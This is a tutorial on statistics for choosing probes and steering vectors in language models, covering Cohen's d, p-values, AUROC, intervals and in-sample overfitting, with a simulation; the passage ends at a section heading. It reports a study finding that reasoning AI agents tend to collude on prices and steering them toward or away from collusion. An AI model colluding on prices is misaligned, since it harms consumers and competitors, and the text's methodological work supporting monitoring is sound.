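# Effect sizes, significance tests and overfitting when choosing probes and steering vectors

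## How a vector is extracted and a layer chosen

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and output text. In large language models, they often look for a direction, which is a list of numbers that represents a concept such as honesty, refusal or flattery. They use directions to detect a concept while the model runs, or to push the model's behaviour towards or away from it. Finding a candidate direction takes a few hundred short texts and no retraining.

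Researchers commonly extract one direction at every layer, score each by how well it separates texts that show the concept from texts that do not, and report the best layer's score, often as an effect size (Cohen's d) with a p-value. A high score may mean that the model represents the concept, but it may also result from fitting thousands of numbers and picking the best of dozens of layers. Readers cannot tell which from the reported score alone.

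### Layers, activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it holds a list of numbers, and each layer changes that list. As Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, explains, a layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list on its own. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update to what was already there:

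x′ = x + attention update

x″ = x′ + MLP update

The list is therefore a running sum. Researchers call it the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and they call its value at one layer for one token an activation. Anything added at layer 10 remains part of the sum that layers 11, 12 and onwards use as input. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, found that in two language models, earlier layers put features into small regions of the residual stream and later layers retrieved them from there.

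An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Researchers look for directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts people would recognise along them. Akar traces the intuition to older work on word embeddings, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". If the hypothesis holds for a concept, researchers can find its direction with one subtraction and strengthen the concept with one addition.

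Not every concept corresponds to a single direction. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that refusal occupies a cone of several dimensions and that models can entangle several features. The pipeline below returns a direction even when the concept doesn't have one, because subtracting one average from another always gives a vector.

### From contrast pairs to a score

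In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants a direction for flattery in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activation dimensions. She writes five contrast pairs on each of 20 topics, 100 in total. A contrast pair is two texts that match except that only one shows the concept, such as "That is a brilliant plan for your roses" and "That is an ordinary plan for your roses". Any other consistent difference between the two sides also ends up in the direction. If her flattering texts were always longer, the direction would partly represent length. For this reason, *Persona Non Grata* (2026), which builds vectors for personality traits, uses 200 pairs per trait matched for length, topic and sentence structure.

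She then runs all 200 texts through the model and records the activation at each text's last token in every layer. This gives 6,400 activations of 4,096 numbers each.

At each layer she averages the 100 activations from the flattering texts, averages the 100 from the plain ones, and subtracts. The result is the difference in means:

v = mean(flattering activations) − mean(plain activations)

Many papers average the 100 pairwise differences, which gives the same vector. She could instead train a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts which kind of text an activation came from. A linear probe learns one weight per dimension, so its 4,096 weights also form a direction.

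Next she projects every example's activation onto the direction, which gives a single number for how far the activation lies along it. She multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the direction's length. In two dimensions, for example, the direction (3, 4) has length 5, so the activation (2, 1) has a projection of (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2. Each layer now has 200 numbers, 100 for each class, instead of 200 long lists.

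The direction separates the flattering texts from the plain ones if the flattering texts mostly have high projections and the plain ones mostly have low projections. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), a study of where in a model concepts form, describes separation at a layer as how easily someone could tell from the model's internal state whether a text expresses the concept. Activations are more spread out at some layers than at others, so the distance between the two class averages is a poor measure of separation by itself. Researchers therefore divide it by the spread within the classes. Cohen's d, for example, is the difference between the two class means divided by the pooled standard deviation of the classes.

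She now has 32 values of d. Suppose that layer 17 has the highest. She keeps the layer-17 direction and reports its d.

If she also wants to steer, she adds the direction to the model's activations at layer 17 while it writes, multiplied by a strength α:

activation ← activation + α·v

A positive α should make the replies more flattering, and a negative α should make them less so. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. Checking whether the replies change requires a separate measurement, because the model generates no text in the first six steps.

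### How many vectors she could have had

Each step had alternatives, and published work uses most of them.

She took the last token. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averages over all the tokens of a response. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes one vector from the average over the prompt, one from the average over the response, and one from the prompt's final token. For open-ended replies, Hundia and colleagues compare the average over the response, its last token, and the last token before the response begins, reasoning that each captures the behaviour at a different stage.

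She took the difference in means. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare this method with using a classifier's weights and with two versions of principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They prove that adding the difference in means to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, measured by average squared error, than adding any other single vector. Principal component analysis can miss this vector. If every positive activation were its negative partner plus the same fixed vector, the difference in means would recover that vector exactly, but the pairwise differences would all be identical and so would have no principal component. In their multiple-choice tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference in means gave the highest accuracy on all seven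 behaviours, but in open-ended writing the classifier's direction did better on three of the seven. These results don't settle which method is best, so a researcher who tried two could justify keeping either.

Papers differ most in how they choose the layer. *Persona Matters* fixes one layer at about half the model's depth, based on earlier work, and does not tune it. *Persona Vectors in Games* computes vectors at all 28 layers and focuses on layer 20, where the effects were "stable and interpretable". *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) selects the layer separately for each scenario, and the selected layers in Gemma-3 12B range from 3 to 41.

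Papers also differ in the units they use for steering strength. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that handles images and text, the directions at layers 22 to 24 have lengths of 33 to 59, while the activations there have average lengths of about 244 to 391. A strength of 1 would push roughly seven times as far if measured in activation lengths rather than direction lengths.

A plausible menu for the flattery example multiplies out as follows.

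| Choice | Options | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | 32 |
| Token position or averaging | 3 | 96 |
| Extraction method | 4 | 384 |
| Prompt set (first draft, rewritten draft) | 2 | 768 |
| Steering strength | 6 | 4,608 |

That makes 768 directions that she could score for separation and 4,608 ways to steer. Few people run them all. The published sweep in Hundia and colleagues covers 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour, and sweeping all three of their token positions would take 330. But a researcher who tries the last token, dislikes the result and switches to an average has still tried two options, even if she reports only one. The 768 directions are also far from independent, since neighbouring layers share most of their running sum.

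### Which data did what

The standard way to avoid overfitting in machine learning when choosing among many candidates is to use separate examples for each step. Researchers compute the candidate directions on training data, choose among them on validation data, and measure the result they report on test data, once, after they have made all their choices.

Hundia and colleagues use this division in their multiple-choice experiments, with 300 examples per behaviour for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. They build each vector from the training examples, choose the steering strength and layer with the best accuracy on the validation examples, and report accuracy on the test examples. They compute their separation score on the same training examples that they used to build the vector. This reuse is acceptable because they use the score only as a quick guide to which layers are worth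 steering, and they check that guide against test accuracy.

The flattery researcher has no such division. Her 100 pairs built all 32 directions, chose layer 17 and supplied the d that she reports.

### A published case

Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that AI agents which reason step by step tend to collude on prices, and that regulators should require certification before such agents make market decisions. They use steering vectors to support part of the argument. The main experiments use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 28 layers and 3,584 activation dimensions, in a simulated market where two agents set prices over 300 periods. The outcome measure is profit gain, where 0 is the profit at competitive equilibrium and 1 is a monopolist's profit.

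To find examples, the researchers played ten games, restarted them from each period and simulated ten short continuations to estimate how much profit would follow. They kept the 50 periods that most favoured collusion and the 50 that most favoured competition, which they count as 100 paired examples, presumably because two agents act in each period. For each example they averaged the activations over the tokens of the agent's reasoning, leaving out the prompt to exclude details of the particular game. These pairs are less closely matched than the roses, because the two halves come from different moments of play and reasoning about a high price differs from reasoning about a low price in more ways than how collusive it is.

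They then computed a difference in means at each of the 28 layers, projected the high- and low-collusion examples onto it, and plotted Cohen's d by layer. They describe no held-out examples for this plot, so the d values appear to come from the same examples used to build the vectors. They write in the appendix that separation is strongest at layers 12 to 22, which is hard to reconcile with their statement in the main text that it is high at the beginning and end of the network. The pattern described in the appendix supports their choice of layer 18, but if the main text is right, they chose that layer despite high separation elsewhere.

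Riemer and colleagues chose layer 18 based on both d and a steering test. They steered the agents in new games at four layers and correlated steering strength with profit gain. The correlation was 0.974 at layer 18, 0.814 at layer 12 and about zero at layer 26. At layer 0 it was −0.909, which was not statistically significant. With steering at layer 18, profit gain ranged from 0.013 at the most competitive setting to 0.781 at the most collusive, compared with 0.442 without steering.

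This is evidence about behaviour, because it comes from new games that the agents played. But steering was tested at only 4 of the 28 layers, and the comparison that helped to pick layer 18 also supplied the main result for that layer. Further tests reduce the second concern. When both agents were steered, the effect on profit gain held at two other price scales. It also held in a game with three steered agents, and in four of five models from another family, with the vector added about two-thirds of the way through each model.

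### Three claims that one number may have to carry

A reader who meets "d at layer 17" in the flattery example could take it as support for any of three claims.

The most modest claim is that flattery can be read from the model's activations. Separation is the right kind of evidence for this, as long as it also appears in texts that weren't used to build the direction.

Another claim is that layer 17 is the best layer. This claim compares 32 scores, so the gap between layer 17 and the other layers must be larger than the variation from using a different set of 100 pairs. It must also specify whether the layer is best for probing or for steering, since the two can differ. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), which tests multimodal models, probes are most accurate at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, while steering has its largest effect at layer 20.

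The most ambitious claim is that the direction changes behaviour, and d is at most weak evidence for it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, compares several directions at layer 12 of a Llama model. The direction with the strongest linear separation, a variant of the difference in means, raised the paper's measure of the intended behaviour only from 0.132 to 0.156 and also caused refusals and repetition. An average of four probe directions, which separated the examples less well, raised the same measure to 0.530.

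## What Cohen's d and a p-value say about a projection

Suppose that at layer 17 the projections of the flattering texts average 14, those of the plain texts average 10, and both groups have a standard deviation of 2. The averages are two standard deviations apart, so Cohen's d is 2.0. The full formula is

d = (mean₊ − mean₋) / s_pooled

s_pooled = √[((n₊ − 1)s₊² + (n₋ − 1)s₋²) / (n₊ + n₋ − 2)]

where n is the number of texts in a class and s is the standard deviation of their projections. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, use the discriminability index d′, which replaces the pooled variance with the plain average of the two variances. For classes of equal size, d and d′ are the same number.

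Because Cohen's d divides by the spread, it can be compared across models as well as layers. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, used two collections of social media posts to compute a self-harm direction in four small models. The raw gap between class averages was 3.1 for a Llama model on one collection and 6,767 for Gemma-3-4B on the other, but the d values were 1.26 and 1.18.

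Cohen's d for a projection must use the spread along the direction. *The Concept Allocation Zone* uses a separation score that divides by the total within-class spread over all dimensions. If 4,096 dimensions vary equally, the total variance is 4,096 times the variance along any one of them, so that score is not comparable with a Cohen's d.

In small samples d comes out slightly too large on average. Hedges' g corrects this:

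g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₊ + n₋) − 9))

Hedges' correction reduces a d of 0.8 to a g of 0.77 with 12 texts per class, and a d of 2.0 to a g of 1.99 with 100 per class. It assumes the direction was fixed in advance, so it doesn't correct the much larger inflation from computing d on the same texts used to build the direction.

### Paired and unpaired d

Because the flattery texts come in pairs, the researcher could also subtract each plain text's projection from its partner's, and divide the mean of the 100 differences by their standard deviation. Statisticians call the result d_z. If both classes have the same standard deviation and the projections within pairs have correlation r, then

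d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

The two versions are equal at r = 0.5, but at r = 0.9, d_z is more than twice d. Contrast pairs tend to have a high r because both texts in a pair share a topic and most of their wording.

If the class averages at layer 4 are 11 and 10, again with standard deviations of 2, d is 0.5. If r is also 0.98, the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.4, and d_z is 2.5. Comparing this 2.5 with the unpaired d of 2.0 from layer 17 would wrongly suggest that layer 4 separates the classes better.

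The relevant version of d depends on the use. At layer 4, assuming normal distributions, a random flattering text has a higher projection than a random plain text 64% of the time, but higher than its own partner 99% of the time. A monitor that checks a model's replies for flattery has no partner text to compare with, so the unpaired d is the relevant one. The paired d measures how consistently the projection rises when someone adds flattery to a given text.

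*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives an example with ten ratings of each of two films. If different people rated the films, d is 1.13 and p is 0.022. If the same ten people rated both, the same numbers give a d_z of 1.50 and a p of 0.001. Lakens considers d_z defensible for some questions but generally recommends dividing by the spread of the scores themselves, even for paired data, for instance by the average of the two standard deviations (d_av). *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a study of word and colour associations, reports both d_z and d_av where the data allow it.

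### What a p-value is

A p-value is the probability, under a stated statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *P-values*, a 2020 review article, illustrates this with coin tosses. If a coin is fair, ten tosses give nine or more of the same face about 2% of the time, and seven or more about 34% of the time. Nine heads therefore have a p-value of 0.02, and seven heads have a p-value of 0.34.

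The usual model for projections assumes that the two classes have the same true average, that the texts are independent of one another, and that nobody used them to choose the direction. A small p-value means that the data fit poorly with these assumptions taken together. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016), which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, Wasserstein and Lazar write that a small p-value can cast doubt on the null hypothesis or on the underlying assumptions. In the flattery example, two assumptions are false because the pairs come in groups of five per topic and the direction was built from all 200 texts. Those two facts alone could produce a tiny p-value.

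A p-value is not the probability that a direction is useless. Suppose a researcher tests 100 directions, of which 10 separate the classes and 90 don't. With a threshold of 0.05, about 4.5 of the 90 useless directions will pass. If the test detects 80% of the real ones, 8 of those will pass too. About 36% of the significant directions are then useless, even though each has a p-value below 0.05.

The misreading appears even in *Biostatistics*, a primer for clinicians, which equates a p-value below the threshold with "a real difference". The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) defines the p-value correctly but adds that a small one suggests a relationship "unlikely to be due to random chance alone". Wasserstein and Lazar warn that a p-value does not measure the probability that chance alone produced the data.

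### How the sample size enters

To get a p-value for the difference between two averages, researchers commonly use a t-test. The t statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, which is the amount by which the difference would typically vary from sample to sample. With n texts in each class,

t = (mean₊ − mean₋) / (s_pooled × √(1/n + 1/n))

The first part of this, the difference over s_pooled, is d. The square root equals √(2/n), and dividing by it is the same as multiplying by √(n/2). So

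t = d × √(n/2)

A large t, and hence a small p, can come from a large d or from many texts.

A direction with a d of 0.2, tested on 5,000 texts per class, gives t = 0.2 × √2,500 = 10 and a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²³. But the direction is nearly useless as a detector, because the two classes overlap almost completely. Wasserstein and Lazar write that, given enough data, "any effect, no matter how tiny, can produce a small p-value."

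With a d of 0.8 and 12 texts per class, t = 0.8 × √6 = 1.96 and p is about 0.06. With so few texts, t has to exceed about 2.07, rather than the familiar 1.96, for p to fall below 0.05. The result isn't significant by the usual convention, but the estimated d is four times as large as in the first case. The data are compatible with anything from no separation to a great deal of it, so they don't show that the direction fails to separate the classes. More texts would settle the matter.

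### From d to detection

A more concrete measure of separation is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher projection than a randomly chosen negative one. This probability is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is 0.5 when the projections carry no information about the class and 1 when every positive example has a higher projection than every negative one.

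If both classes follow normal distributions with the same variance, AUROC follows directly from d. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between a random positive and a random negative projection has mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The probability that this difference is above zero is

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The last column of the table uses the same assumptions and gives the share of plain texts that a detector would wrongly flag if someone set its threshold to catch 90% of the flattering ones.

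| d | AUROC | Plain texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 4% |

Even a d of 3 may not be enough if the concept is rare. If 10 of 1,000 replies are flattering, a detector with this d that catches 9 of them would also wrongly flag about 42 others, so more than four in five of the replies it flags would not be flattering.

Papers often describe d with labels from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who suggested 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and writes that the only reason to use them is that a finding is too novel to compare with related ones. Even a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal for an intervention that reduced suicides. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros describe d values from 0.71 to 1.26 as "large-effect separability", but 0.71 is below Cohen's value of 0.8 for a large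 effect and corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.69.

Cohen's labels, which call a d of 0.8 large, suit interpretability research poorly. In a behavioural experiment, people differ for many reasons that the experimenter can't control, and the experimenter usually decides beforehand what to measure. An interpretability researcher writes texts to differ in one respect and then computes the direction that best captures the difference, which makes a d of 0.8 much easier to reach. It is better to judge d by what the direction's use requires, such as a false-alarm rate acceptable for a monitor, or to compare it with the d that other directions reach on the same texts.

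### Reporting an interval

A different set of texts would have given a different d. For a fixed direction and independent texts, the standard error of d is approximately

SE(d) = √(2/n + d²/(4n))

The first term comes from uncertainty about the two averages, and the second from uncertainty about the spread. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the method's assumptions hold, about 95% of the intervals computed this way from repeated samples will contain the true value.

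| Case | SE | 95% interval for d | The same interval as AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2, 5,000 per class | 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.55 to 0.57 |
| d = 0.8, 12 per class | 0.42 | −0.03 to 1.63 | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| d = 2.0, 100 per class | 0.17 | 1.66 to 2.34 | 0.88 to 0.95 |

The approximation is good enough for most purposes. For the film ratings in Lakens, with ten per group and a d of 1.13, it gives an interval of 0.19 to 2.07, while Lakens obtained 0.16 to 2.06 by bootstrapping. To bootstrap, a researcher draws many new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and recomputes d for each. The formula ignores the matching in contrast pairs, so bootstrapping is better for them, provided the researcher draws whole pairs. The flattery researcher would need to draw whole topics, because pairs on the same topic resemble one another.

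A useful report would be "unpaired d = 2.0, 95% interval 1.7 to 2.3, AUROC 0.92, 100 texts per class", followed by whether any of those texts were used to build the direction.

Intervals also help readers avoid reading too much into small gaps between layers. On the second collection of posts, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros report a d of 2.20 at layer 14 of a Llama model and 2.08 at layer 27. With 300 posts per class, each d has a standard error of about 0.1, nearly as large as the gap. Because both layers processed the same posts, the proper check is to resample the posts, recompute both values each time and find an interval for their difference.

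### Where d misleads

All the conversions above assume a particular distribution shape, and real projections can differ from it in ways that a single number does not show.

Skew is one such departure. If 90% of the flattering texts have the same distribution of projections as the plain ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining 10% lie 6 units higher, then d is only 0.37 and AUROC is 0.55. But a threshold of 4 would catch nearly all of that 10% and about 3 plain texts in 100,000, so it would rarely flag a text and would almost always be right when it did. This may happen in practice, since *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) argues that transformers concentrate reliable concept signals in the tail of the distribution. A histogram of the two classes would show the pattern.

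A few extreme activation dimensions can lower d more. Suppose that one dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and a class difference of 30, while 100 other dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 and a class difference of 0.5, all varying independently. The difference in means gives the first dimension a weight of 30 and each of the others a weight of 0.5. Projections onto this direction are almost entirely noise from the first dimension, so d is 0.31. Without that dimension, d would be 5. Dividing every dimension by its standard deviation before computing the direction would also raise d to about 5.

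A similar effect might explain a puzzling result in the self-harm study. On the first collection, Gemma had the highest probe AUROC of the four models (0.82) but the lowest d (0.71). Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros infer that Gemma's self-harm signal is spread over many dimensions, where a probe can use it but a difference in means can't. A few very large, noisy dimensions would produce the same pattern, and Gemma's raw gap of 6,767 on the other collection shows that its activations can be very large. Recomputing d after rescaling the dimensions would help distinguish the two explanations.

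Unequal variances are a problem for d mainly when the classes also differ in size. Suppose the plain texts have a standard deviation of 1, the flattering ones have a standard deviation of 3, and their averages differ by 2. With classes of equal size, d is 0.89. With 1,000 plain texts and 100 flattering ones, the pooled standard deviation mostly reflects the plain class, and d rises to 1.52 though neither distribution has changed. The index d′ stays at 0.89, and under normal distributions it still converts correctly to AUROC. When the spreads differ substantially, Lakens recommends Glass's Δ, which divides by the standard deviation of one chosen group, usually the control group. With the plain texts as the control group, Δ is 2.0.

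Averages can also hide examples that point the other way. If the flattering text has a projection 1 unit higher than its partner in 80 pairs and 1 unit lower in 20, the mean difference is 0.6 and t is about 7.5, which is highly significant. Yet the 20 reversed pairs might be all the pairs from four topics, on which flattering text consistently projects lower. Braun and colleagues found similar reversals in behaviour when they steered a Llama 2 model on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Every way of writing the training prompts shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, but about a third of individual answers shifted the opposite way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between sets. A paper can show how common reversals are by reporting the fraction of reversed pairs alongside d, which takes one extra line.

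Braun found that d′ correlated significantly with AUROC and two other measures of overlap across the same 36 sets. This supports using d′ to rank datasets, but d′ may still describe a particular dataset poorly.

### Intervals or tests

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether researchers should report p-values. Wasserstein and Lazar trace the 2016 statement partly to George Cobb, a statistician who asked why so many schools teach p = 0.05. He answered that schools teach it because journals use it, and that journals use it because that is what schools taught. In 2015 the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values.

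The argument for reporting intervals instead is that they show both the size of an effect and the uncertainty about it. In the first two rows of the interval table, the useless direction has a lower p-value than the promising one, but the intervals show that the first has a reliably tiny effect, while the effect of the second is unknown. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?* quotes the American Psychological Association manual's instruction to base interpretation on point and interval estimates wherever possible. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found some evidence that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests and are less inclined to declare an effect simply present or absent. But many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

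Defenders of testing reply that some decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to keep a direction, and that a test limits how often pure noise gets through. The 2020 review calls p-values the first line of defence against being fooled by randomness. In 2019, an editorial in one of the American Statistical Association's journals recommended abandoning "p < 0.05" and "statistically significant", and the association's president set up a task force to make clear that this was not official policy. The *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021) concluded that p-values and significance tests, properly applied and interpreted, "should not be abandoned". It also says, "Thresholds are helpful when actions are required."

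Wasserstein and Lazar accept that practical decisions are often binary, but they object to basing those decisions on the p-value alone. None of the studies surveyed in *Beyond the p Value Dichotomy* supported relying on the p-value by itself.

For projections, a confidence interval for d is usually a better choice than a p-value because it can also be used to test whether d differs from zero. A 95% interval that excludes zero corresponds closely to p < 0.05, and the same interval can be compared with other thresholds, which are usually more relevant than zero. Suppose the flattery researcher needs an AUROC of at least 0.90 for a monitor, which requires a d of about 1.81. Her t statistic is 14 and her p-value is below 10⁻³⁰, but her interval runs from 1.66 to 2.34, which includes values below 1.81. Even if her texts were independent and had not been used to build the direction, she could not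 yet claim that the direction is good enough for the monitor.

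## Testing a direction on the data that built it

The flattery researcher computed her d of 2.0 on the same 200 texts that she had averaged to get the direction. This is an in-sample result, whereas a held-out result comes from texts not used to build the direction. The distinction matters because a difference in means separates its own training texts even when the two classes don't differ at all, and in thousands of dimensions it separates them very well.

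### Why the training texts always separate

The direction v is the difference between the two class averages, so the gap between those averages along v equals the length of v. That length is positive unless the averages are identical, which practically never happens with two different sets of texts. The "flattering" texts would therefore have the higher average along v even if the researcher had assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

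The gap is large because v contains a small share of every training text's activation. Suppose the activations are pure noise, with 4,096 independent numbers per text, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 100 positive texts contributes a hundredth of its activation to the positive average. Multiplying a text's activation by its own contribution, entry by entry, and adding the products gives about 4,096/100, or 41. Doing the same with the contributions of the other 199 texts gives a sum with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 9, because the positive and negative products mostly cancel.

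So positive texts score about 41, with a standard deviation of about 9. Negative texts enter v with a minus sign, so they score about −41. The two classes are roughly nine standard deviations apart, even though every number came from the same random generator. A new text wasn't used to build v, so it scores around 0 whatever its label.

### How large d and t are when there is nothing to find

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the general case needs a short derivation. It uses a simplified model in which all texts are independent, each class has n texts, and the activations of both classes come from the same normal distribution. Principal component analysis can find uncorrelated axes for any set of activations. The variances along these axes are λ₁, λ₂ and so on.

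The average of n texts has a variance of λ/n along an axis, so the difference between two averages has a variance of 2λ/n. Adding this up over all axes gives the squared length of v, which is also the squared gap between the classes:

gap² ≈ (2/n) × Σλ

The variance of the projections is an average of the λ values, weighted by how much of v lies along each axis. Because v is itself noise, it tends to lie mostly along the axes with the most variance, and the average weight of an axis is λ/Σλ. This gives

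variance of projections ≈ Σλ² / Σλ

Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives Cohen's d:

d ≈ √(2k/n), where k = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The quantity k is the effective dimension, the number of directions over which the activations really vary. Since t equals d × √(n/2),

t ≈ √k

The sample size n cancels out of t because, as texts are added, the accidental difference between the averages shrinks at the same rate as the standard error the t-test compares it with. Collecting more data therefore reduces the in-sample d but does not correct the p-value.

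With 100 texts per class and 4,096 equally varying dimensions, d is about 9 and t is about 64. With an effective dimension of 50, d is about 1 and t is about 7, still a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. On 100 new texts per class, d would be about zero in both cases, with a standard error of 0.14.

By these formulas, the researcher in the flattery example should expect an in-sample d of 2.0 from 100 texts per class even if the classes don't differ, provided the effective dimension at layer 17 is about 200.

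Contrast pairs raise that figure, because matched texts share much of their noise, and subtracting their activations removes it. If the activations within a pair have a correlation of r in every dimension, the unpaired d falls to √(2(1 − r)k/n). With r = 0.9, 4,096 equal dimensions give a d of 2.9 instead of 9, and a d of 2.0 would require an effective dimension of about 2,000. Careful matching therefore makes the in-sample d less misleading, but it doesn't improve the paired p-value, because a paired t-test divides by the smaller spread of the differences and its t is still √k, or 64.

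### Effective dimension

If three axes each have a variance of 1, the effective dimension is 3²/3 = 3. If they have variances of 10, 1 and 1, it is 12²/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation lies along one axis.

A few extreme activation dimensions can greatly reduce the effective dimension. The model in the previous section had one dimension with a standard deviation of 100 and 100 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1. Its effective dimension is 1.02, so with 100 texts per class and no true difference, the in-sample d would be about 0.14. Dividing every dimension by its standard deviation, which helped recover the real signal in that example, raises the effective dimension to 101 and this baseline d to 1.4. Rescaling can reveal a real difference, but it can also increase overfitting, so a rise in the in-sample d after rescaling is weak evidence of improvement.

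Estimating k from the training texts themselves gives too low a value, because 200 texts can't show variation along more than 199 axes. In the simplified model, 200 texts would yield an estimate of about 189 if the true value were 4,096, and about 40 if it were 50. The approximate correction is

1/k ≈ 1/k_estimated − 1/(2n − 2)

This correction works acceptably when k is well below the number of texts. When k is much larger, the correction becomes unstable because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so the researcher would need activations from many more texts of the same kind.

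### When the difference is real

Now suppose that the model does represent flattery. The true class averages are δ standard deviations apart along one axis, and the activations vary equally in k dimensions. The estimated v is the true difference plus noise. Since the two are almost perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, their squared lengths add:

in-sample d ≈ √(δ² + 2k/n)

On new texts, the noise part of v contributes nothing to the gap but still makes up part of its length. Only the part of v that lies along the true difference helps:

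held-out d ≈ δ² / √(δ² + 2k/n)

With δ = 2, k = 4,096 and n = 100, the true difference contributes 4 to the squared length of v and noise contributes about 82. The in-sample d is 9.3, and the held-out d is 0.43. On new texts, a perfect estimate of the direction would give an AUROC of 0.92, while the estimated one gives 0.62.

The in-sample d is almost the same whether or not there is a true difference. It is 9.3 when the true difference is 2 and 9.05 when there is none, and that gap is smaller than the variation of about 0.5 from one random sample to the next.

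| Texts per class | In-sample d, δ = 0 | In-sample t, δ = 0 | In-sample d, δ = 2 | Held-out d, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.05 | 64 | 9.27 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 2.86 | 64 | 3.49 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 64 | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.29 | 64 | 2.02 | 1.98 |

More data helps to find the direction. With 10,000 texts per class, the held-out d is close to the true value. If the effective dimension is 50, then 100 texts per class are nearly enough, since the in-sample d is 2.24 and the held-out d is 1.79. A low held-out d can therefore mean that the model has the direction but the researcher has too few texts to estimate it.

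### A simulation to check the numbers

The following Python program draws random "activations", builds a difference in means, and computes d on the same examples and then on new ones.

```python
import numpy as np

n, dims, gap = 100, 4096, 0
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
shift = gap * np.eye(1, dims)   # moves one dimension only

def draw():
    positive = rng.normal(size=(n, dims)) + shift
    negative = rng.normal(size=(n, dims))
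    return positive, negative

def cohens_d(positive, negative, v):
    a, b = positive @ v, negative @ v
    spread = np.sqrt((a.var(ddof=1) + b.var(ddof=1)) / 2)
    return (a.mean() - b.mean()) / spread

positive, negative = draw()
v = positive.mean(axis=0) - negative.mean(axis=0)
print("in-sample:", cohens_d(positive, negative, v))
print("held-out:", cohens_d(*draw(), v))
```

According to the formulas, the first number should usually be between 8 and 10, and the second between −0.3 and 0.3. Setting dims to 50 should lower the first number to about 1. With 4,096 dimensions and gap set to 2, the two numbers should be about 9.3 and 0.43. In a single run, the second number can differ from 0.43 by 0.2 or 0.3, so it is worth averaging over 20 seeds.

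Normal random numbers only roughly approximate activations, but the same check also works for more complicated procedures. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) recommends it for brain imaging. Researchers run their entire analysis, unchanged, on simulated data that contain no effect, and see how often they find one.

### Why the inflation can misrank layers

Effective dimension varies between layers: it is low where a few dimensions dominate and higher where variation is more even. The baseline from which fitting inflates d therefore varies too. If all 32 layers had the same effective dimension, they would share a baseline, and their order by d might stay the same despite the inflation.

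Suppose flattery is much clearer at layer 9 than at layer 17, but layer 17 has a higher effective dimension. With 100 texts per class, the formulas give the following.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension k | 50 | 180 |
| True difference δ | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| In-sample d | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| Held-out d | 1.25 | 0.18 |

The researcher would choose layer 17 and report a d of 2.0, even though that layer's direction is nearly useless on new texts and layer 9's is fairly good. Picking the highest of 32 scores would inflate the reported d further.

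The layer plot in the price-collusion study by Riemer and colleagues also appears to be in-sample. With 3,584 dimensions and 100 examples per class, fitting alone could produce a d of up to about 8.5 under the model's assumptions, or about 1 if the effective dimension were 50. The two classes are reasoning about high prices and reasoning about low prices, so some real separation is very likely. But without held-out values or effective dimensions, readers can't tell how much of the difference between layers comes from the representation of collusion.

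### Trained probes and regularisation

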